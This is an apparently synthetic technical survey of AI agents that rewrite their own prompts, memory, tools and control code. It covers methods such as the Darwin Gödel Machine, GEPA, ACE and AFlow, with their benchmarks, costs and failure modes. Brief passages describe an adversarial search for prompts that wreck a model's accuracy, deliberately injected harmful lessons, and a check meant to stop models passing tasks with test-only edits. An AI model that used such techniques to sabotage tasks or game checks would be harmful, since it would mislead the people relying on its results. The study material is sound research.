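# Agents that rewrite their own code, prompts and scaffolding

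## What an agent can change about itself

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug. The model only takes in and returns text, so a program around it supplies the instructions, runs the commands the model outputs and feeds back the results. Over the past few years, researchers have built agents that rewrite parts of this surrounding program, test the new version and keep it if it performs better, usually without changing the model itself.

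The idea is decades older than language models. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could alter its own problem-solving rules and try out the results, because it stored those rules as editable code. But its user had to interpret the output and prune the bad rules by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues. Much of the recent work in effect replaces the user with an automatic test.

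### A base model inside a scaffold

An agent's base model is the trained language model it calls. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it answers. The model retains nothing between calls, so whatever the agent seems to remember is text that the surrounding program sends again.

At the start of a run, the program sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model may reply with a request, such as to run a shell command or open a file. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies without a request or when a time limit expires.

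Ren and colleagues write a self-modifying agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, meaning everything around the model that someone could edit as text or code. They split the scaffold into Σ = (p, m, T, g), where p is the prompts, m is the memory (what the agent stores and how it looks things up), T is the tools and their calling conventions, and g is the control logic, such as retries, routing and safety limits. Many papers from 2026 call the scaffold a harness. The same θ can behave quite differently under two scaffolds, because Σ determines what text the model receives and which of its replies become actions.

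A self-change is a change to the weights θ or the scaffold Σ that persists after a task ends. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its mistake has adapted only within one task, because the conversation disappears when the task ends and the next task starts from the same θ and Σ. Changing the weights takes further training. Scaffold edits are quicker to make and easier to undo, and a person can read them. When researchers speak of frozen weights, they mean that θ stays the same throughout and only Σ changes.

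### What an edit looks like

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The initial version, called the seed agent, has two tools, a shell for running commands and a file editor. Its one prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the project's tests. The editor can only display, create or overwrite whole files, so to change one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines again without a mistake.

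The agent's own scaffold is a folder of Python files. As a programming job it differs little from any other folder of Python files, so the agent can use its editor to change its editor. One of the changes that came out of this, boiled down, was:

```diff
- edit(path, file_text)                 overwrite the whole file
+ str_replace(path, old_str, new_str)   swap one passage for another;
+                                       refuse unless old_str occurs exactly once
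```

The refusal is sensible because the tool can't determine which occurrence to edit if the passage appears twice. It returns an error, and the model can try again with a longer passage. Other edits that led to the best agent changed the remaining parts of the scaffold.

| Part of the scaffold | Seed agent | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Editor shows and overwrites whole files | Editor shows a range of lines and replaces one passage |
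| Control logic | One attempt, whatever comes of it | Program checks the proposed code change and allows up to three attempts, each from a clean copy |
| Prompt | Same instructions every time | Later attempts carry a note asking for a different approach |
| Memory | An over-long conversation ends in an error | Model summarises the older messages; the latest two stay word for word |

The check in the control logic rejects a code change that is empty or touches only test files. Models commonly produce such changes, which fix nothing. Like other software, edits of this kind can have bugs. This check recognises a test file only by how its path begins or ends, so it would accept a change that touches only a test file nested inside a package folder.

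Another edit made the agent produce up to three candidate solutions and use the project's existing tests to help choose among them. This takes more computation on every task, so the extra computation, known as test-time scaling, could also explain any gain.

### Propose, test, keep

Most systems of this kind run the same cycle. An improver, the program that proposes edits, reads the current scaffold, and usually the logs of tasks the agent failed, and writes a change to a copy of the scaffold. Because an edit can break the agent, the new version first goes through quick checks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on software repair, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. Versions that pass attempt a set of tasks, and their scores influence which ones are kept. The next round starts from one of the kept versions.

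Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, call this pattern evaluate-and-select and point out that testing M versions on N tasks takes M × N complete runs of the agent. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one 60-task evaluation at about $350, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. At that rate, 80 versions would take 4,800 runs and cost about $28,000 if every version reached the full 60-task evaluation.

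The designer of a self-improving agent must decide what it can edit. Some systems allow edits only to a single prompt, others to a store of notes, a set of tools or the whole code repository. Tighter limits reduce the possible damage and make it easier to trace a gain to its cause, but they also rule out any design that would require changing something else. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the code that stores its old versions and picks which one to edit next.

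The program that improves an agent may be separate from it and never change. If the improver is part of the program being edited, the system is self-referential, and one edit can in principle make later edits better. In practice, a system can fall between the two. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the failure logs and proposes one feature, which the agent then implements in its own code. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to the agent doing the diagnosis as well, but they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them. A system described as "self-improving" may therefore get its ideas from a different model.

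The edit then needs to be evaluated, usually with a task score. The score is one number for the whole program, so it doesn't show which of several changes helped. ELITE, which Ren and colleagues built as an alternative to evaluate-and-select, doesn't run new versions on benchmark tasks during its search. Instead, it writes several changes to the same parent version, and a language model reads the resulting code and combines the changes that fit together. The combined version replaces its parent if it runs and passes basic operating checks.

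On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, the seed agent solved 60.0%. The agents that ELITE produced solved 85.6% on average, and those from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 86.7%. That gap is smaller than one task (1.7 points), so the two performed about equally well. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the checks on whether a version works at all. The loop seems to need some signal from running the code, but at least in this setting it did not need task scores.

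The builder must also decide which versions of the agent to keep. A builder who keeps only the newest version has nothing to go back to when an edit makes the agent worse. Keeping only the best version avoids this, but the search can then miss designs whose first step lowers the score. An archive of earlier versions lets new versions start from ones other than the current best, so the search can still reach those designs.

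### Tests in place of proofs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The proof starts from axioms about the program's hardware, code and environment. In practice, nobody can prove this for an agent built on a language model, because the effect of even adding a search tool depends on the model's training and the task. Current systems instead make the edit and measure the result.

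That puts the weight on the tasks, and four sets of them recur in this literature.

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and one report, and must change the code to fix the problem, often in several files. An attempt passes if the changed code passes tests that the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a subset from which human reviewers removed the tasks that nobody could solve as written. Zhang and colleagues thought it likely in 2025 that the makers of language models had trained on SWE-bench, in which case part of a high score is recall.

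Polyglot is less famous and, they thought, less likely to have entered the training data. Its tasks are small exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, such as scoring a game of bowling, and the agent writes most of each solution from scratch in one file. The public leaderboard reports pass@2, which lets the agent see the results of the real tests once and try again. Zhang and colleagues report pass@1, in which the agent submits its answer without seeing those results, so comparing their figures with the leaderboard's understates their agent. Pass@1 restricts feedback from the benchmark but does not limit computation, so an agent that drafts three solutions, runs its own tests and submits one of them still counts as pass@1.

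Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system, rather than on writing code alone. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task contains a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment in which the agent works), a test suite, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. An agent's score is the share of tasks on which its work passes the test suite.

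ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a collection of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions about the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, so an agent does not simply pass or fail it.

The score measures how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels weigh more and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice the human number on a level gets a quarter of the credit. The organisers have released 25 games and hold back another 110. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a scaffold can add reasoning, tool calls and internal retries without lowering the score. For example, the model could write its own simulator of the game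 and plan in it.

### Search tasks and held-out tasks

When a system selects edits by their scores on a set of search tasks, its scores on those tasks are not a fair measure of the result, because the selection favours edits that happen to suit them. A fair measure needs held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the edits.

The tasks used to evaluate agents during the search can be narrow. The Darwin Gödel Machine first evaluated its agents on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from just two projects, 35 from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. An edit could therefore be kept because it suited those two codebases.

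*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for search and 53 held out, balanced for difficulty, and let its system work only with the 36. Before any edits, the benchmark's reference agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 21 of those 36 tasks (58.33%).

Luck can also have a large effect on figures like these. If an agent had an independent 58% chance of solving each of the 36 tasks, twenty identical, unedited agents would solve 21 tasks on average, but the best of them would probably solve 26 or 27. Reporting only the best score would then show a rise from 58% to more than 70% with no real improvement. The inflation is smaller on real tasks, because an agent solves some every time and others never, but it still grows with the number of versions tried. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated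 Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), work on evolving harnesses typically reports the peak pass rate over many rounds, usually on a single set of tasks with nothing held out. Testing the seed agent and the chosen version on tasks that neither the improver nor the selection rule has used would correct for this, and takes little compute compared with the search.

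## Improving the prompt and the stored context

The smallest change a self-improving system can make is to edit the text given to the base model. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, only the prompts p and the memory m change, while the tools and the control logic stay as the developer wrote them. New instructions cannot contain a syntax error or take away the agent's ability to open files, so text edits avoid most of the breakages that caused the Darwin Gödel Machine to lose nearly half of its new agents.

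Models respond to wording in ways that are hard to predict, so prompt optimizers have to run the program to find out whether an edit helps. The optimizers differ mainly in how much information they use from a failed run. Older ones use only the score, while later ones also have a language model read the record of the run and diagnose the mistake.

### Choosing instructions and examples

In the early 2020s, developers built multi-step programs out of long hand-written prompt templates, which they adjusted by trial and error. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a programming framework that automates this adjustment. The developer declares each model call by its inputs and outputs, for example "question, documents → answer", and connects the calls with ordinary code. A compiler then produces the prompts. It needs example tasks and a metric because it chooses prompts by running the program and scoring the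 output.

Suppose a program answers trivia questions by searching an encyclopedia with the user's question, writing a second query from the results, searching again and answering. The example tasks include the right final answers but not the right second queries, so when an answer is wrong, the score doesn't show which prompt to fix.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, an optimizer for programs that call a language model in several steps. It splits each step's prompt into an instruction and a few worked examples. A language model drafts several instructions for each step from information about the program and its data. To get the worked examples, MIPRO runs the program and, when the final answer is right, treats each step's input and output as a good example for that step.

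In the experiments in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), MIPROv2, the updated version of MIPRO, prepared 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for every step, which gives a two-step program 18⁴, or 104,976, possible configurations. MIPRO scores a few configurations on small random batches of tasks, fits a statistical model that predicts how the untried ones would do, and uses the predictions to choose what to try next. In 2024 it beat its baselines on five of seven programs with Meta's Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy.

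### From mutation to written criticism

*Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves a population of prompts instead of picking from a prepared list. Each member typically holds two task-prompts, which are instructions for approaching a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt, for example by simplifying it or adding a hint. The language model applies the mutation-prompt, and the search favours members whose task-prompts score well. One task-prompt evolved for mathematics was "Show all your working".

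Promptbreeder also occasionally rewrites its mutation-prompts, which makes it self-referential on a small scale, although the rules of its search stay fixed. It outperformed the leading prompting strategies of 2023 on common arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks. Those results are now mostly of historical interest because current reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so telling them to show their working adds little.

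A score of zero in Promptbreeder shows that a prompt failed, but not why. *TextGrad* (2024) replaces the score with written criticism, using a procedure borrowed from neural network training. In training, an error signal passes backwards from the output so that each weight gets its own correction. TextGrad passes comments backwards through a program in the same order.

In the trivia program, a language model might comment that the answer gave the population of one parish when the question asked about the whole island group. TextGrad then gives a model that comment, along with the answering step's inputs and output, and the model writes how the inputs should have been different, in this case that the documents should have covered the island group. Repeating this one step further back produces advice about the second search query. TextGrad collects the comments on each prompt from every later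 step that depended on it, and a model revises the prompt to address them.

These comments only loosely resemble real gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change reduces the error, whereas a comment is a model's guess, and a wrong guess about the final answer distorts the feedback on every earlier step.

### One iteration of GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines written feedback with a population of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for the program. The developer splits the example tasks into a feedback set, which the improver can read, and a validation set, which influences the search only through its scores.

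Take the trivia program again, with five validation questions. After a few rounds the pool might hold these three candidates, where 1 marks a correct answer:

| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed prompts) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

C entered the pool because it beat its parent on a small batch of feedback questions, but then did badly on validation. A search that always builds on the candidate with the best average score would choose B every time and never return to C.

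GEPA instead finds the best score on each question and lists the candidates that reach it. A and B tie for the best score on Q1 and Q5, B alone has the best score on Q2 and Q3, and C alone has it on Q4. GEPA then removes every dominated candidate. A candidate is dominated if another does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. B dominates A, but nothing dominates C, because no other candidate solves Q4. The remaining candidates, B and C, form the Pareto set. GEPA picks the next parent from this set at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each candidate has the best score, so B has a 4/5 chance and C a 1/5 chance.

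Say the draw picks C. The rest of the iteration goes like this:

1. GEPA takes the program's prompts in turn, and it is the turn of the prompt that writes the second search query.
2. The program runs with C's prompts on three questions from the feedback set and gets one right. The evaluator returns the scores and a note on which relevant documents each search missed.
3. A language model receives the current prompt, the records of the three runs, the scores and the notes. In one failed run the question concerned an island group, but the search never got beyond one parish. The model writes a new prompt with an added rule: if the first documents cover only part of the place in question, search for the wider region.
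4. The program runs with the new prompts, candidate D, on the same three questions and gets two right. If D had not improved on C, GEPA would have dropped it at this point, after only six runs.
5. D runs on all five validation questions and solves Q2, Q4 and Q5, for an average of 0.6.

D solves everything that C solves and more, so D replaces C in the Pareto set. B now has the best score on four questions and D on three, so their chances of being picked next are 4/7 and 3/7. If the budget ran out here, GEPA would return B, because it returns the candidate with the highest average score. But D, which can answer Q4, is still in the search, and one of its descendants may also solve the questions that B solves and D doesn't. An optional merge step can also combine two candidates that share an ancestor and have since changed different prompts.

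The iteration took eleven runs, five of them for validation. On real tasks, validation takes up a far larger share of the runs. Agrawal and colleagues used 300 validation questions for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, so each accepted candidate took 306 runs.

The Pareto rule can keep a poor candidate in the set because of one lucky answer. It still beat two alternatives in Agrawal and colleagues' ablation, a test that swaps out one component at a time. Over four tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the Pareto rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

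### What GEPA gained

The main experiments covered six tasks: HotpotQA, fact-checking claims against documents (HoVer), following precise output constraints (IFBench), answering queries without leaking personal data (PUPA), and two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math). These are the average test scores:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
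| GRPO (changes the weights) | 48.9 | not run |
| Trace | not run | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not run | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

Trace is another optimizer that learns from written feedback. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, got 24,000 runs per task, against 1,839 to 7,051 for GEPA. It scored higher than GEPA on AIME, 38.0% against 32.0%, so changing prompts did not beat changing weights on every task. For the comparison with MIPROv2, the researchers capped GEPA's runs at MIPROv2's count, to within about 10%.

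The gains were uneven, which the averages hide. On HotpotQA, GEPA added 20 points with Qwen3 8B and 31 with GPT-4.1 mini. The seed instruction for the second search query was one line that named the input and output fields but left out the goal of finding what the first search had missed. Much of the gain probably came from stating that goal. GPT-4.1 mini's ten-point gain on AIME is equivalent to only about three problems, because the test has 30 problems, each attempted five times.

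### A growing list of lessons

GEPA rewrites the whole prompt each time. This works for a page of instructions, but an agent that uses dozens of software tools may need hundreds of small facts about them, and a model that rewrites a long text tends to shorten it.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang and Hu behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) describes an agent losing nearly all its notes in one rewrite. The agent was working on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday applications such as email through code. It used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its accumulated notes after each task. At step 60 the notes held 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the agent scored 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. Zhang, Hu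 and colleagues call this context collapse.

Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the notes as a whole. It stores them as separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often the entry helped or harmed. An entry might read:

```text
[api-014]  helpful: 6  harmful: 1
The contacts service returns one page at a time.
Keep requesting pages until one comes back empty.
```

A model acting as the generator attempts a task and marks which entries in the stored context were useful or misleading. A reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary code, rather than a model, adds these to the context and updates the counts of useful and misleading marks. A further step compares the entries by meaning and merges near-duplicates.

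With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA and 46.0 for a prompt filled with worked examples. It reached 57.2 without access to the correct solutions, because the agent could still learn from whether each call succeeded or returned an error. On two financial benchmarks, ACE raised the average from 69.1 to 81.9, compared with 72.5 for GEPA and 70.9 for MIPROv2.

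A version of ACE that rewrote its lessons in full, instead of storing them as separate entries, scored 56.9 on AppWorld's normal test split. The complete method scored 70.3 and the unedited agent scored 53.3. Most of the gain therefore came from the way ACE stores its lessons.

The margin depends on the model and the task. With GPT-5.1, the comparable gain on the same test split was 6.0 points instead of 17.0. On a benchmark of database queries, ACE averaged 52.9 and GEPA 52.2, but GEPA did better on the harder questions.

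ACE can also learn while it works, by attempting each task once and then updating its notes. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, builds on ACE for this setting, which resembles deployments where actions have lasting consequences and the agent may not get a second try. ACE's procedure for taking notes is fixed, but *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves both the notes and the procedure. It reports 13.6 times faster training than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, so the best length seems to depend on the task.

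### Do these methods still help reasoning models?

GEPA's main experiments used small or mid-sized models from 2025. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two newer open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt makes small edits to a file of instructions and keeps an edit only if it improves a selection score. Both optimizers started from a one-line prompt.

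On 250 held-out mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from completing answers in a form the automatic grader could read. Qwen's gain remained on the problems where both prompts produced a response.

On 500 HotpotQA questions, neither optimizer improved either model. For Qwen, GEPA's search ended with the original one-line prompt. This is consistent with the 20-point gain in GEPA's own tests, because the task was different. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two relevant ones, so it did not have to write a search query. A reasoning model apparently needs little advice on how to read documents it has already been given. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither optimizer found an improvement.

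Other tests from 2026 are similarly mixed:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers eight models on chess puzzles. Optimization moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from behind two rivals to ahead of both, but some optimizers found nothing better than the original prompt and returned it.
- In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt brought DeepSeek-V3.2 to 100% on algebra questions and 94.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hand-written prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published percentages fit test sets of only 36 questions, on which one answer is worth 2.8 points.
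- *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to an already hand-tuned prompt for a model that reviews another agent's tool calls. It gained 1.5 points on one part of the benchmark and 2.8 on another.

Together, the results suggest that the optimizers mostly supply what the starting prompt left out. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar pattern in much smaller Qwen models that rewrote their own one-sentence instructions. On a question-classification task, 75% to 100% of first rewrites improved on the original. Across their tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced.

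### When text is enough, and what it costs

Editing the prompt or stored context is enough when the model fails only because it lacks information that can be written down, such as the expected answer format, a convention of the field or a quirk of a tool. A builder can check this by adding the missing information to the prompt by hand and rerunning a few failed tasks. If they still fail, an optimizer that makes the same kind of edit is unlikely to do better.

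Changing the prompt or stored context can't fix some failures. An agent that needs to retry from a clean copy of the code needs new control logic, which calls for a search over whole workflows. The base model can also limit performance. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that prompt changes moved the score in the AIMO 3 mathematics contest by about 2 points out of 50. Replacing gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b, at the same number of attempts per problem, raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

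The search is often cheap. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, and the whole chess study cost around $800 for 141 optimization runs and 24 baseline evaluations. Agent tasks use far more text. On AppWorld, GEPA's search used 204 million input tokens, about two-thirds of them to validate candidates, while ACE used 39 million.

Running the optimized prompt may cost more than optimizing it, because the program sends the longer prompt with every call. In *Reinforced Agent*, GEPA's prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens for those gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points. In the chess study, optimization made all but one of the models more expensive to run. Giummarra and colleagues' Qwen model answered mathematics problems faster with GEPA's prompt but used more tokens, so response time is not a reliable measure of cost.

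ACE's agent read about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, against 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount cut ACE's input bill by 82.6% from full price. GEPA's shorter prompt would get the discount too, so ACE may still cost more to run than GEPA.

### How prompt edits go wrong

**Gains that exist only in the validation score.** With 16 validation items, Hu and Tang found, GEPA's validation scores overstated the real gain by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2's by 7. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how large a gain luck alone can produce. If an optimizer tries k versions that are no better than the original on n validation tasks, the best of them will appear to gain about

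σ/√n × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the score difference between the new and the old version. For SkillOpt on mathematics with DeepSeek, n was 50, k was 20 and σ was 0.24, which gives 8.3 points. The observed gain of 6.0 was smaller than that, and it shrank to 0.4 on held-out problems. GEPA had tried only three versions on 100 problems, for a noise level of 3.4 points. Its gain was also 6.0, and 4.4 points of it survived. The formula treats the versions as independent, which successive rewrites of one prompt are not, so it serves as a warning and not as a test.

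**Optimized prompts can fit the training examples too closely.** GEPA instructs its reflection model to collect "all niche and domain specific factual information" and put it in the prompt. One of the resulting HotpotQA prompts suggests the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", a harmless detail apparently left over from a training question. On IFBench, however, the test uses kinds of constraints that do not occur in the training data, and Qwen3 8B scored 28.2% with GEPA's merged prompts, against 36.9% with the seed prompts. Names, dates and answers from the training tasks are a visible sign of this problem in a prompt, but a drop in scores on new types of task is more serious.

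A model can lose detail when it rewrites stored notes. A sudden drop in length is a sign of this, as in the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122. The program can check the length before it accepts a rewrite and keep the previous version as a backup. Gradual losses are harder to notice because each version looks like a reasonable summary of the last.

**Wrong lessons that accumulate.** ACE depends on feedback that separates good attempts from bad ones. One of its financial tasks is to label items in company filings, where a wrong label causes no visible failure. When ACE learned during the test without the correct labels, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also made the reflector insert harmful lessons on purpose. With one bad update every five steps, accuracy was 76.1%, not far below the normal 78.3%, but with a bad update at every step it fell to 66.7%. The clearest sign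 of harmful lessons is a score below that of the unedited prompt, so it is useful to keep running the original on a sample of tasks.

Instructions in a prompt can interfere with one another. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for additions that lower the score without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that scattered trivia about honey and dolphins around an ordinary formatting rule. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, because most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer. An optimizer that aims for higher scores would reject that prompt, but a long prompt built up through small additions can contain milder conflicts of the same kind. These tend to produce answers that the grader cannot read, so the share of unreadable answers is worth logging alongside the score.

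## Searching for better scaffolds with a separate improver

Making an agent check its work before it stops, or look up a similar solved problem before it answers, requires new code around the base model. Several research groups have used a separate improver to write that code, and the improver stays the same throughout the search.

When the improver is separate from the agent, a bad edit can break the agent but not the improver, and the improver can run on a stronger model than the agent. But the improver gets no better at its job, however long the search runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tries to overcome this limit by having a coding agent edit itself.

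### A library of agents

In 2024 most automated methods tuned prompts and left the rest of the agent unchanged. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) searched over whole agents written as Python code. Its method, Meta Agent Search, gives the improver, called a meta-agent, a framework of fewer than 100 lines that can call a model and format prompts. The meta-agent writes one function that takes a task and returns an answer. That function can contain any Python code, so the search space in principle includes every agent that can be programmed.

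The archive starts with well-known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each iteration then goes like this:

1. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code.
2. It reviews its own design twice, to make sure that the idea is new.
3. The agent attempts a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
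4. The agent goes into the archive with its score, whether the score is good or bad.

The meta-agent is prompted to seek high scores and interestingly new ideas, and it borrows freely from designs in the archive, with no rule for choosing a parent. The archive holds only code and scores, so the meta-agent gets no record of how an agent arrived at a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues list the analysis of detailed logs as future work.

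Keeping weak designs helped on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The best agent combined three feedback ideas that had appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12 but had not scored well at first.

The searches used GPT-4 as the meta-agent and the much weaker GPT-3.5 as the base model. These are scores on held-out questions from four other benchmarks:

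| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimizer (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains are large on reading and mathematics, but on general knowledge and science they are about the size of the margin of error, roughly 3 points either way. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions, and scaffolds of this kind don't add knowledge. Many of the discovered agents also draft several answers, criticise them and combine the best, so some of the gain may come from test-time scaling. The table doesn't include the number of model calls per question, so the size of this effect is unclear.

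The ARC result is weaker than it looks. The best agent found by the search scored 13.7%, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed one. But the test had only 60 questions, each asked five times, and the margins of error overlap. Hu and colleagues also picked their top agents by test accuracy, so the 60 questions were no longer strictly held out.

A search on ARC ran for 25 iterations, each using 20 validation questions asked five times. This took about 2,500 agent runs, though each run only had to answer a short question.

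### A tree of workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2024) made the search space smaller and gave the improver a better record of its past attempts. AFlow edits workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls joined by code. The improver can change the prompts and the code between the calls, but not the model or its settings. It also gets ready-made building blocks called operators, such as one that collects several answers and picks among them, and one that runs a program against tests.

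AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The method grows a tree of options and returns more often to those that have done well. In AFlow, each node is a complete workflow, and each child is its parent with one edit.

Before the search, AFlow runs a blank template five times on the validation questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most between runs. This avoids testing workflows on questions that the model always or never answers correctly, which can't be used to tell workflows apart. The remaining questions are also the noisiest, however, so AFlow runs each new workflow five times and averages the scores.

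To choose the next parent, AFlow takes the few best workflows plus the blank template and gives workflow i, with score sᵢ, the probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of candidates, s_max is the best score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every candidate an equal share of a fifth of the probability. The second favours high scores.

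Suppose three candidates score 60, 58 and 50 points out of 100, and the last is the blank template. Their chances of being selected are 61%, 31% and 8%, so the search mostly refines its best workflow but sometimes starts again from the template. A builder who reuses the formula should check the scale of the scores, because writing the same scores as 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50 gives each candidate a chance of about one in three, and performance then has almost no effect on the choice.

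The improver then receives a record of every edit tried on the chosen parent and whether it helped, along with logs of the workflow's answers next to the expected ones. The search stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores level off.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the improver and GPT-4o mini as the base model, AFlow averaged 80.3% on the held-out parts of six benchmarks of question answering, coding and mathematics. A single plain call to GPT-4o mini averaged 72.8%, and the best hand-designed method, which asks the model five times and takes the most common answer, averaged 76.0%. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report a 5.7% relative improvement over that method, which is a gain of 4.3 percentage points. The gain came mostly from the harder benchmarks. It was 9.8 points on a set of Python exercises and 0.8 on grade-school mathematics.

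In the same comparison, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2%, worse than the plain call. A rival group ran the search on a different base model, so this is not a clean replication. Still, the result shows that a search over code can end with a lower score than it started with.

AFlow is cheap for this field. Another group's search at the recommended settings cost about $44 (*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, 2025).

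### A coding agent with the full history

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, as the improver. The agent edits a single Python file that contains the prompts, memory, retrieval of stored examples and control flow. After each evaluation, Meta-Harness saves the candidate's source code, scores and traces, which record every prompt, tool call and reply.

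One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of this material, far more than a model can take in at once, so the improver looks through the folders with command-line search tools. In a run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it opened a median of 82 files per iteration, about half of them old source code and half traces.

Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing a parent, so the improver can build on any earlier version. The program tracks the Pareto set, here the scaffolds that no other beats on both accuracy and the amount of text sent to the model. After the search, the builder can pick a more accurate scaffold or one that sends less text.

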